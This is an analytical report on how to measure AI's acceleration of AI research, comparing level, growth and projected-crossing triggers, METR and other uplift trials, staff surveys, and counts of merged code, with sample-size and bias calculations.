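- The doubling time, *T*, is the number of months in which *m* doubles. It expresses how fast the speedup is growing.
- The projected crossing time, τ, is how long *m* will take to reach a dangerous level *M* if it keeps growing at the same rate.

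They are related by

τ = *T* × log₂(*M*/*m*)

### Two companies

Suppose one company's algorithmic speedup is steady at 2x, while another's is only 1.3x but doubles every six months. The growing company's speedup passes 2x in just under four months and reaches 3x in about seven and 10x in about eighteen. A trigger set at a level of 2x would flag only the steady company today, but over those eighteen months the growing company makes 79 months' worth of normal progress, compared with 36 for the steady one.

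A level trigger also gives less warning when the speedup is growing faster. Davidson sets his alarm at 2x and his danger level at 3x. The growing company would go from 2x to 3x in three and a half months, while a company whose speedup doubled once a year would take seven months.

A projected-crossing trigger corrects for this by going off when τ falls below the time needed to prepare. If safeguards take a year to build and the danger level is 10x, the trigger goes off at 5x for a company whose speedup doubles every year, at 2.5x for one whose speedup doubles every six months, and never for the steady company.

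### The case for and against using growth

The main argument for triggering on growth is that a feedback loop should produce it and a one-off tool should not. Also, some measurement errors don't affect the growth rate. A method that always overstates the speedup by a fifth still gives the correct doubling time.

That only works if the error stays the same. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that Anthropic staff put their productivity at 2x with AI in February 2026 and at 4x with Mythos Preview, which he annualises to about 16-fold growth. He doubts the absolute figures and cites Greenblatt's estimate that the true gain with Mythos Preview was about 1.6x. Shrinking both survey results by the same proportion would put February at 0.8x, meaning that AI had slowed the staff down. That is hard to believe, so if Greenblatt is right, the overstatement probably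 changed between the surveys. The growth figure also depends on the type of average used. The 2x in February was a median, and starting from the mean of 2.5x cuts the annual growth from 16-fold to less than sevenfold.

A trigger based on growth alone would also miss a company whose speedup was large but steady. At a constant 5x, a company would make five years' progress every year without setting it off. And it could go off while the speedup was still small. By Amodei's first account, AI's contribution to Anthropic's speed at least tripled in the six months to February 2026, but AI was still making the company only 15% to 20% faster.

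The Amodei example measures growth in the gain above 1x, not in the multiple itself, and the two can give very different projections. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x in November 2026, and in one version of their forecast they also assume 1.2x in May. If the multiple keeps growing by the same factor every six months, it doubles about once a year and reaches 10x around May 2029. If the gain above 1x, which rose from 0.2 to 0.7 over those six months, keeps growing by its own factor instead, the speedup reaches 10x in November 2027. Anyone setting a growth trigger therefore has to specify which of the two it uses.

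### Why growth is harder to measure

A growth estimate compares two noisy readings, so errors in either one affect it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's benchmark estimate as 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, or roughly a factor of 1.37 either way. For the ratio of two independent readings this noisy, the margin would be √2 times as large on a log scale, or a factor of 1.55 either way.

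If the readings are six months apart, the growing company's speedup doubles between them, but the measured increase could easily be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x. Its estimated doubling time would then be anywhere from under four months to more than sixteen. The steady company's speedup could appear to have grown by half. Waiting a year between readings narrows the growing company's estimated doubling time to between about five and nine months, but by then its speedup is 5.2x.

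Even this calculation is optimistic, because METR's reading draws on about a year of models. To look for growth within that year, an analyst would have to split it in two. Each half would have half as many models over half the time, so its trend would be about 2.8 times as uncertain, and the change between halves would be about four times as uncertain as the original reading. It could therefore be hard to distinguish a sudden step to 1.9x in October 2025 from a steady climb through the year.

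Changes in the data can also look like growth. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, six weeks before he discussed METR's 1.9x. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one was a lower bound and part of the later rise came from adding internal models. Treating them as measurements of the same thing would imply a doubling time of about four months.

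Projected crossings also have forecasting error. Lifland and colleagues forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7x speedup in November. When they also require 1.2x in May, the date moves later, because the implied growth is slower than in most of those simulations. Less than three months before METR's report, even their most aggressive version of the model had given a less than 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup in November. Anyone relying on that forecast would have expected the speedup much too late.

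### Cotra's extrapolation from 2x

A steady algorithmic speedup can hide rapid growth in researcher uplift because, as Cotra argues, uplift has to keep rising just to maintain a faster pace. If research effort normally has to double every year, and hiring and new chips provide exactly that, maintaining a 2x speedup takes fourfold growth in uplift each year.

With these numbers, the steady company's researcher uplift doubles every six months, as does the growing company's algorithmic speedup. A trigger based on growth in researcher uplift would flag the steady company, but one based on growth in algorithmic speedup would not.

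Cotra then extrapolates from the doubled pace of model improvement. Anthropic's researchers may now do in about a month what used to take them a year. Better models should speed them up further, which would bring still better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds like this, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation is valid only if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI. Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes other developers' models. With α and *s* at 0.5, a 1.4x capability speedup requires a researcher uplift of about 3x, compared with 9x for a doubling, so the extrapolation would start much lower.

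Labour also has to stay useful as it outgrows the supply of chips. As Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*, the doubling is evidence against a very low compute ceiling, but a bottleneck could still appear at higher speeds. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check how far that finding extends.

Finally, each new model has to raise uplift faster than ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of about 4x in April and informally report about 12x now, which is roughly 6.6-fold growth a year. That growth would hold algorithmic progress at about 3.3 times its normal pace if effort normally has to grow by half each year, 2.4 times if it has to double, and 1.9 times if it has to triple. Cotra estimates the current algorithmic speedup at 2x to 3x, so even if the staff reports are accurate,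 they are consistent with both a steady pace and an accelerating one.

Davidson says part of the speedup came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, and not from AI labour. But if each unit of research effort now yields more progress, the feedback loop is also stronger. Sceptics who doubt AI's contribution so far for this reason therefore weaken one part of Cotra's argument but support another.

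### Combining level, growth and persistence

Published triggers combine these quantities in different ways. The table applies several designs to the two companies' algorithmic speedups, assuming that measurement is perfect and that OpenAI's "several months" means three.

| Trigger | Steady company at 2x | Growing company, now 1.3x | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of 2x | Today | In 4 months | Ignoring fast progress because it isn't accelerating |
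| Doubling time under a year | Never | Today | Missing a feedback loop while it is small |
| Projected to reach 10x within a year | Never | In 6 months, at 2.5x | Having too little time to prepare |
| Anthropic's: 2x observed or expected, with further acceleration likely | Never, if the company expects a level pace | Today, if the company expects the doubling | Recognising acceleration late, or counting a one-off jump |
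| OpenAI's: 5x for several months | Never | In 15 months, at 7x | Reacting to a brief spurt |
| Level of 1.5x and a doubling time under a year | Never | In 5 weeks | Reacting to a small one-off gain |

Anthropic's design can reverse the result of a plain level trigger, flagging the growing company today and leaving out the steady one. Allowing for expectations makes sense because, as Zinner explains, faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing of 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. Expectations also help when the level is too close to the threshold to tell whether it has been crossed. METR calculated that the private figures in Anthropic's August risk report implied a speedup of 1.97x, and no available method can distinguish that from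 2x.

The word "expect" has no time limit, which is a weakness. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A deadline, such as an expected doubling within twelve months, would at least let outsiders check the forecast afterwards. Another drawback is that the clause on further acceleration would let a company stay at 2x for years without meeting the threshold.

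OpenAI's persistence requirement addresses a problem Todd raised in May about Mythos Preview. The model appeared to represent six months of progress in two, but a single model could be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. He suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. METR's estimate for the year to October suggests that the acceleration lasted, so waiting would have confirmed it.

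The faster research is moving, the more progress happens while waiting for confirmation. The growing company reaches 5x after about a year. During three more months of confirmation, it makes 18 months' worth of normal progress and accelerates to 7x. If those three months started at 2x, it would make only seven months' worth of progress and end at 2.8x. Requiring a speedup to persist therefore suits a low threshold better than a high one. OpenAI has a reason to be careful, because its threshold triggers a halt, but it could start confirming at 2x and keep the halt at 5x.

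A trigger that combines a low threshold with a growth condition flags the growing company within five weeks and ignores a tool that gives a one-time rise to 1.5x. But the growth condition is subject to all the measurement error described above. With readings six months apart and as noisy as METR's, even a 1.5-fold rise could be chance. The design is therefore better suited to starting outside reviews and more frequent measurement than to stopping development. It also needs a separate level trigger, without a growth condition, to catch a company whose speedup is high but no longer growing. With that second trigger set at 2x, the design would flag the steady company today and the growing one in five weeks.

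## Experiments that measure the speedup, and how small an effect they can detect

An uplift study is an experiment that compares work done with AI to work done without it. Detecting a large speedup takes few tasks. Under the assumptions given below, about 13 in each group are enough to detect a 3x speedup. The bigger difficulty is that the people and tasks AI helps most tend to be missing from the experiment.

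### How an uplift study works

The term covers many designs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it doesn't specify how a study works, what it estimates or which way the effect goes. METR's design, the best known for programming, randomises tasks. Developers list work they already intend to do and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decides whether each task is AI-allowed, meaning developers may use any AI tool or none, or AI-barred, meaning they may not use generative AI. Developers record how long each task takes.

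The coin flip doesn't depend on how hard a task is, so any difference in average time should come from AI or from chance. Listing the tasks beforehand also matters, because if METR only counted finished tasks, AI could raise the count by leading developers to split their work into smaller pieces.

METR estimates the effect with a regression on the logarithm of task time:

log *T* = constant + *b* × AI + *d* × log *F* + error

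Here *T* is the time taken, AI is 1 if the task allows AI and 0 if it doesn't, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including the forecast removes much of the variation caused by differences in task size. The task speedup is e^(−*b*).

METR's first trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which is a little different from the effect of using it. In a sample of the trial's screen recordings, developers didn't prompt an AI model on 16% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and they broke the rule against using AI on about 6% of the tasks where it was barred.

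### METR's trials of 2025 and 2026

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI, although the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

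That result is now out of date because the models are nearly two years old. Even at the time, the result applied to people who knew their code unusually well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. METR thought the evidence was stronger for the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measured effect than for the slowdown itself.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses the typical variation between medical or economic trials to estimate how much the effect could differ in other settings. Based on the economic trials, the same tools could make tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, on average. Taking 55% less time is a speedup of about 2.2x, so the first trial doesn't rule out large gains in other settings, even in early 2025.

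METR (2026) published results from a second trial in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks across 143 projects and included 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Speedup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.2x (0.92x to 1.6x) |
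| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.2x) |

METR reported the result for returning developers as a "speedup of -18%". The minus sign means these developers took less time with AI. Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect.

METR trusts neither estimate, and its *February 2026 progress report* describes the method as "now unreliable". More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more reluctant. It thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimates.

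Some of this had already begun in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. But at that stage few tasks were lost after random assignment, and the losses were balanced. Developers failed to complete seven AI-barred tasks and six AI-allowed ones. They also dropped 24 tasks on purpose, mostly because the work was too hard or no longer relevant.

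### Trials closer to AI research

No published randomised trial appears to cover the research staff of a leading AI company. The closest is *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which measured how long people take to reproduce a result from a published paper. Five people worked on 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences, in 50 sessions. In half the sessions, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long.

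The true speedup on these tasks is probably higher, because five of the 25 sessions without AI hit a three-hour limit and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with AI, the agent did all the work after a person started it. But the five participants also co-wrote the study, and they had no independent way to check whether a reproduction was correct. Reproducing a known result is also easier to specify than finding a new one.

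Working faster with AI can also leave people with a poorer understanding of their code. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites an experiment with 69 students, researchers and professional developers who each worked with and without AI. With AI, the median share of a task that they completed more than doubled, but their median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A time ratio wouldn't measure this loss of understanding, which could matter a great deal if people are supposed to oversee AI-written research code.

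Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that gives quantitative social scientists access to Claude Code, its coding agent. It has published the opening survey of 1,260 researchers but said the experimental results would come later.

### How many tasks are needed

Task times vary a lot, so a small trial can miss a real speedup by chance. Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 95% confidence level. For a true speedup of *m*, this takes

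*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *m*)²

The 1.96 comes from the confidence level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. σ is the standard deviation of log task time within a group. If σ is 1, a task one standard deviation above average takes about 2.7 times as long as an average one.

METR's published interval for its first trial implies a standard error of 0.079 on a log scale. With 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-barred tasks, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.62 for real programming tasks, after adjusting for the developers' forecasts. Research tasks are harder to forecast, so a σ of 1 is a reasonable cautious value for them.

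| Speedup to detect | Tasks per group, σ = 1 | Tasks per group, σ = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1,730 | 660 |
| 1.5x | 96 | 37 |
| 2x | 33 | 13 |
| 3x | 13 | 5 |
| 10x | 3 | 2 |
| 2x as distinct from 1.5x | 190 | 73 |

The smallest sample sizes are too low, because the formula assumes that σ is known, and a trial with three tasks per group couldn't estimate it. Still, the required sample falls steeply as the speedup grows. Confirming that a 2x speedup is above 1.5x takes nearly six times as many tasks as showing that AI helps at all. The comparison with 1.5x is more relevant to a threshold, which has to separate neighbouring values.

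The formula can also be solved for a trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect the trial would usually detect. This was a speedup of about 1.25x in METR's first trial. In the second trial, it was about 1.5x for the returning developers and 1.2x for the new ones. All three groups were too small to detect a 1.1x speedup reliably, but they would almost certainly have been large enough to detect a 3x speedup on the tasks that developers submitted.

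### Why the number of developers matters

The formula treats every task as independent, though one developer's tasks have a lot in common. Recht (2025) objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* that METR's analysis assumes AI changes everyone's speed by the same factor, and that the times couldn't be independent because the developers chose the order of their tasks. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) uses METR's data as a teaching example and suggests a hierarchical model, which can let the benefit from AI differ between developers.

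In a simple version of that model, *D* developers each complete *k* tasks in each group. The uncertainty is then

variance of the estimated log speedup = τ²/*D* + 2σ²/(*D* × *k*)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the log speedup across developers. Giving each developer more tasks shrinks only the part that contains σ. The rest, τ²/*D*, shrinks only if the trial recruits more developers.

If τ is 0.4, a developer one standard deviation above average gets about 1.5 times the average speedup. Even with unlimited tasks, an experiment with 16 developers could not then reliably detect a speedup below 1.3x, and detecting 1.1x would take about 140 developers. With the same τ, σ at 1, and ten tasks per developer in each group, distinguishing a 2x speedup from a 1.5x one would take about 35 developers.

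The true τ was probably modest in METR's first trial, since Becker and colleagues got a similar interval when they allowed for correlation between tasks done by the same developer. It may well be larger now that some people run several agents at once and others run none.

Nadgir and colleagues measured a 2.11x speedup in a trial with five participants. The standard error was only 0.09 on the log scale, but with so few people the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.8, so the interval runs from roughly 1.6x to 2.7x. They could rule out a 1.5x speedup for the kind of work these five people did, but could not tell whether the speedup was above or below 2x.

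### Why a larger sample would not solve the main problem

A leading AI company could easily find 35 researchers and a few hundred tasks. But a larger trial would be just as biased if the people and tasks most affected by AI stayed out of it. This bias also grows with the speedup, because the more AI helps, the more a developer loses when a task is randomly assigned to be done without it.

One developer in METR's second trial said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. Suppose someone like him has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI makes him 1.1 times as fast on six of them and ten times as fast on the other four, and he submits only the six. The trial would measure a speedup of 1.1x. Across all ten tasks, AI would cut his time from 100 hours to about 59, a speedup of 1.7x.

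Even a trial with all ten tasks could overstate the saving in total hours. METR's regression would give 2.7x here, because it averages the logs of the time ratios and so weights every task equally. Total hours would fall by a smaller factor, because the tasks AI barely helps with take up most of the remaining time. A company with a 2x threshold would therefore have to specify in advance which average it meant.

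Statistical adjustment can't recover the missing tasks. If they include some with a tenfold speedup, nothing in the remaining data resembles them. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, made a rough allowance for the missing tasks. In the data METR released, AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer it helped most. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. This gave a 20% cut in task time, or a 1.25x speedup, but TFD stressed that it was not a real correction.

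Running agents in parallel causes a different error. Suppose a developer runs three agents for three hours and finishes three tasks that would each have taken three hours by hand. He has done nine hours of work in three, a 3x speedup. The trial shows that speedup if he records only the hour of attention he gave each task, but shows none if he records three hours for each. Some of METR's participants said it was hard to log their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran.

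For some tasks, there is no completion time without AI to use as a baseline. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system of that name, analyses 769 task records from 56 participants. The participants used AI on 96.5% of the tasks for which they gave a clear answer, and judged some tasks infeasible without it. A trial has to leave out these infeasible tasks or set a time limit, and either choice lowers the measured speedup.

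Some biases make AI look more useful than it is. Becker and colleagues point out that developers who rely on AI may lose some of their skill at working without it. A 2026 trial could then show a speedup partly because developers had become slower without AI than they were in 2023. Developers may also accept lower quality from AI in return for speed. But the errors METR identified in its own trial mostly lowered its estimate. A measured 3x on a fair sample of tasks would therefore be good evidence of a large task speedup. If volunteers can hold tasks back, a measured 1.2x is only weak evidence that the task speedup is small.

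A task speedup also differs from a research speedup. METR asked for clearly described tasks of at most two hours, while research includes choosing the question and waiting for experiments to run. By Amdahl's law, if half of a researcher's work sped up by Nadgir and colleagues' 2.11x, the whole job would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if all of the work sped up 2.11 times, models overall would improve only about 1.2 times as fast, with α and *s* at 0.5.

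### Holding back only the newest model

Comparing the newest model with the one before it can reduce refusals. Developers would keep tools they already find useful, so they would have less reason to withdraw or to hide their best tasks. The result would also suit a trigger based on growth, because it directly measures how much each new model adds.

Sample size becomes a problem again, because the difference between two successive models is small. If the newest model makes people 1.3 times as fast as the previous one did, detecting the difference takes about 230 tasks per group when σ is 1, or 88 when σ is 0.62.

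A company could estimate the total speedup by multiplying the speedups measured from each model to the next. Five steps of 1.3x would give 3.7x. The errors would also accumulate, so if each trial were just large enough to detect its own step, the 95% interval for the total would run from about 2.5x to 5.6x. This method also assumes that the tasks stay comparable, but people take on different work as their tools improve. The total would leave out the first model's speedup over having no AI unless a trial had measured that too.

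### Experiments within companies

An employer could remove much of the selection bias by requiring people to take part and drawing tasks from its normal queue of work. It could also release each new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks early, so that nobody would lose access to tools they already had.

Three field experiments at companies, with 4,867 professional developers, found that access to an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that at two of these companies, access to GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, raised the weekly number of proposed code changes by 12.9% to 21.8% (Microsoft) and 7.5% to 8.7% (Accenture). These experiments counted output instead of timing tasks fixed in advance, so the gains could partly reflect smaller tasks.

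Randomly assigning people, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI stops them from choosing which tasks to include in the experiment. But METR notes that this design worsens selection effects in who takes part and has less power to detect an effect, because each worker is no longer compared with themselves. If developers' ordinary speeds differ by a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale, a trial with eight people in each group could reliably detect only speedups of about 2x or more, however many tasks each person did.

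Sharing between colleagues also narrows the measured difference, because a researcher without the newest model still benefits from code and results that others produced with it. Randomising whole teams that rarely work with each other would reduce this effect, but few companies have enough such teams.

### Fixed tasks and tests of AI alone

METR's other ideas include paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks, as Nadgir and colleagues did. Fixed tasks prevent participants from withholding tasks, but whoever picks them can raise or lower the measured speedup. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same AI research tasks. They rate this as moderately feasible, say the cost of expert participants is a main obstacle, and warn that results from different years may not be comparable because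 the participants' skills differ.

Some methods don't need a comparison group that works without AI. METR examined 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code to see whether transcripts could give an upper bound on the productivity gain. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents receive the research question behind a good but unpublished study. Experts who know the work then grade the agents' papers as they would for a leading conference. Shadow evaluations cover much more of the research process than a two-hour programming task does. But they measure the quality of AI's research when it works alone, and a company can't convert that into a speedup multiple without further assumptions.

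### Controlling the computing power

AI may make researchers look faster partly because it lets them run more experiments. A trial should therefore give the groups with and without AI the same compute for experiments, or it will mix the effect of AI with that of extra compute. It should also measure a research result, such as how much participants given a fixed amount of time reduce the cost of training a small model.

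Varying compute as well would help with a bigger uncertainty, which is the value of α, the weight of labour in research. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, doubling experiment compute while labour stays the same multiplies research output by 2^(1−α). That is 1.6x if α is 0.3 and 1.2x if α is 0.7, the two ends of Greenblatt's range. Telling these apart would take about 200 projects per group if σ for project output is 1. If each project took one researcher a week, the experiment would take about eight researcher-years.

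That is expensive for an outside group but not for a company with hundreds of researchers. The answer would be valuable because any conversion from researcher uplift to model improvement depends heavily on α. Small projects might still give the wrong value for α, since the experiments that matter most at a leading company can need far more compute than any trial could be given.

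## Estimates from staff surveys and counts of code

Trials are slow and expensive, so most published figures for researcher uplift come from asking staff how much AI helps them or from counting what they produce. Both methods probably give figures that are too high. They can distinguish a 1.5x uplift from a 10x one, but not reliably from a 3x one.

### What staff report

The most detailed survey comes from METR, which questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. Anthropic has polled its own staff several times, starting with a 2025 survey in which employees said they used Claude for 60% of their work.

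| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 132 staff | Productivity gain from Claude | 1.5x |
| METR, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Value of their work with AI compared with none | 1.3x recalled for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, 2.5x forecast for March 2027 |
| METR, early 2026 | The same people | Speed on their tasks | 3x |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 16 staff | Productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x |
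| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | About 4x |
| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Informal reports | Not specified | About 12x |

Anthropic reported the Opus 4.6 answers as gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. Cotra uses the 12x figure, which deserves the least weight because it has no stated sample or question.

METR asked about value in three ways, including how many months people would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month", and how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x, well below the 3x for speed.

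Extra low-value work can account for a large gap between speed and value. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with anything else. Her speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if nobody needed the website. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. For the March 2026 poll, Anthropic tried to exclude such work by asking only about projects people "would have been working on regardless". It still expects that the true gain was somewhat below 4x.

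METR also has doubts about its own results. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They know that developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

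### METR's objections to an Anthropic survey

Anthropic used the 16-person survey for more than productivity. In its February 2026 risk report, the survey was the main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in how Anthropic asked it:

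- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 49% chance had to choose the same answer as someone who saw none.
- Five of the 16 people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but did not check the reassuring answers in the same way. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
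- The survey's introduction told staff that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Staff had to judge the most that a model could do after further improvement, although they had not spent much time with it.

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It also objected to the inference, because progress could be very fast even if everyone truthfully answered "no" to the question about replacement. For example, AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction.

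A larger sample would help less than the other changes, because it wouldn't reduce an error that everyone shares. It would reduce only the random error. If people's estimates of their own uplift have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log scale, 16 answers give the average to within about 30%, and 130 answers give it to within about 9%.

### Correcting for overestimates

METR's 2025 trial gives one measurement of that shared error. Developers believed afterwards that AI had given them a 1.25x speedup, but the measured figure was 0.84x, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. For those developers, a survey estimate of 1.5x would have corresponded to no actual speedup. The trial's margin of error gives a range of 1.3 to 1.7 for that factor.

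Applying this to later surveys requires an assumption about how the error grows. It could be a constant ratio, or it could be a constant amount of time. In the trial, developers underestimated the time they needed with AI by 39% of the time the task would have taken without it. The two corrections agree for small speedups and differ greatly for large ones:

| Survey reading | Corrected by a constant ratio | Corrected by a constant amount of time |
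|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1x | 0.95x |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8x | 2.1x |

The second correction turns Anthropic's 4x into 1.6x, which happens to match Greenblatt's estimate of the true gain, as cited by Todd. But the correction can't be right for very large speedups, because it would never give more than 2.6x, even if AI did the work instantly.

Some evidence also supports the constant ratio. In February 2026, when the median answer at Anthropic was 2x, Amodei put the company's overall gain at 15% to 20%. With labour and compute weighted equally, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of 1.3x to 1.4x, so the staff figure would be too high by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. This is only a rough check, since Amodei was guessing too and may have had the whole company in mind.

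Either correction could be wrong for 2026, because people may now overestimate their speedup by less. The developers in the trial were mostly new to their AI tools, and Kwa thinks inexperience explains part of the gap between their estimates and the measured results. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, use these tools all day. Many people have also heard about the trial and may lower their answers because of it.

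Other changes could make it larger. In the 2025 trial, AI didn't seem to change which tasks people did, so speed and value were close to the same thing. People now do a lot of extra work because AI makes it easy, so the two differ more. It is also harder for someone running several agents at once to imagine how the same month would have gone without them.

A newer trial that measured both beliefs and actual times for the same people would settle this, but METR knows of only one study that has measured both, its own from 2025. METR thinks the speedup in its later trial is probably a lower bound, so comparing survey answers with it would make people look more overconfident than they are.

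### What eight times as much code implies

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The figure had been flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

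Kwa worked out what the increase would imply for researchers. He starts with a Cobb-Douglas function for a researcher's output:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and planning experiments. If AI multiplies the amount of code by *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift is

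*U* = *M*^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, about the median of the values that people he asks find reasonable. With *M* at 8, uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. This result depends heavily on β. Uplift would be 2x if coding took up a third of researchers' time and 4.3x if it took up 70%.

Whether code can substitute for other work matters surprisingly little. Kwa repeats the calculation for different values of σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other work:

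| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers move time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires a vast gain in output per hour of coding, and the hours saved let researchers do everything else faster. When σ is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller gain per hour explains the same increase. These effects nearly cancel, so the estimated overall speedup depends little on σ.

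That cancellation is partly luck, because Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive to σ when output has risen by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. If merged code reached 30 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of 3.5x with σ at 0.5, 5.5x with σ at 1, and 8.5x with σ at 2. Code counts will therefore become less informative as they grow. With σ at 0.5, help with coding alone could never produce more than a 4x uplift, so no amount of code would be evidence of a 10x uplift.

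### How the uplift could be below 2x

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who could be compared wrote about 1.83 times as much code per task with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of his model where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa gets an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x, which falls to 1.84x to 2.08x after adjusting for the extra lines.

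Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times over the next two quarters. The newer models don't seem much wordier than their predecessors, so most of the later increase needs another explanation.

People may be writing code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time on code because working with agents is fun, which would break the model's assumption that they divide their time to best advance research. Merged code also still has to pass through the rest of the company, and Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

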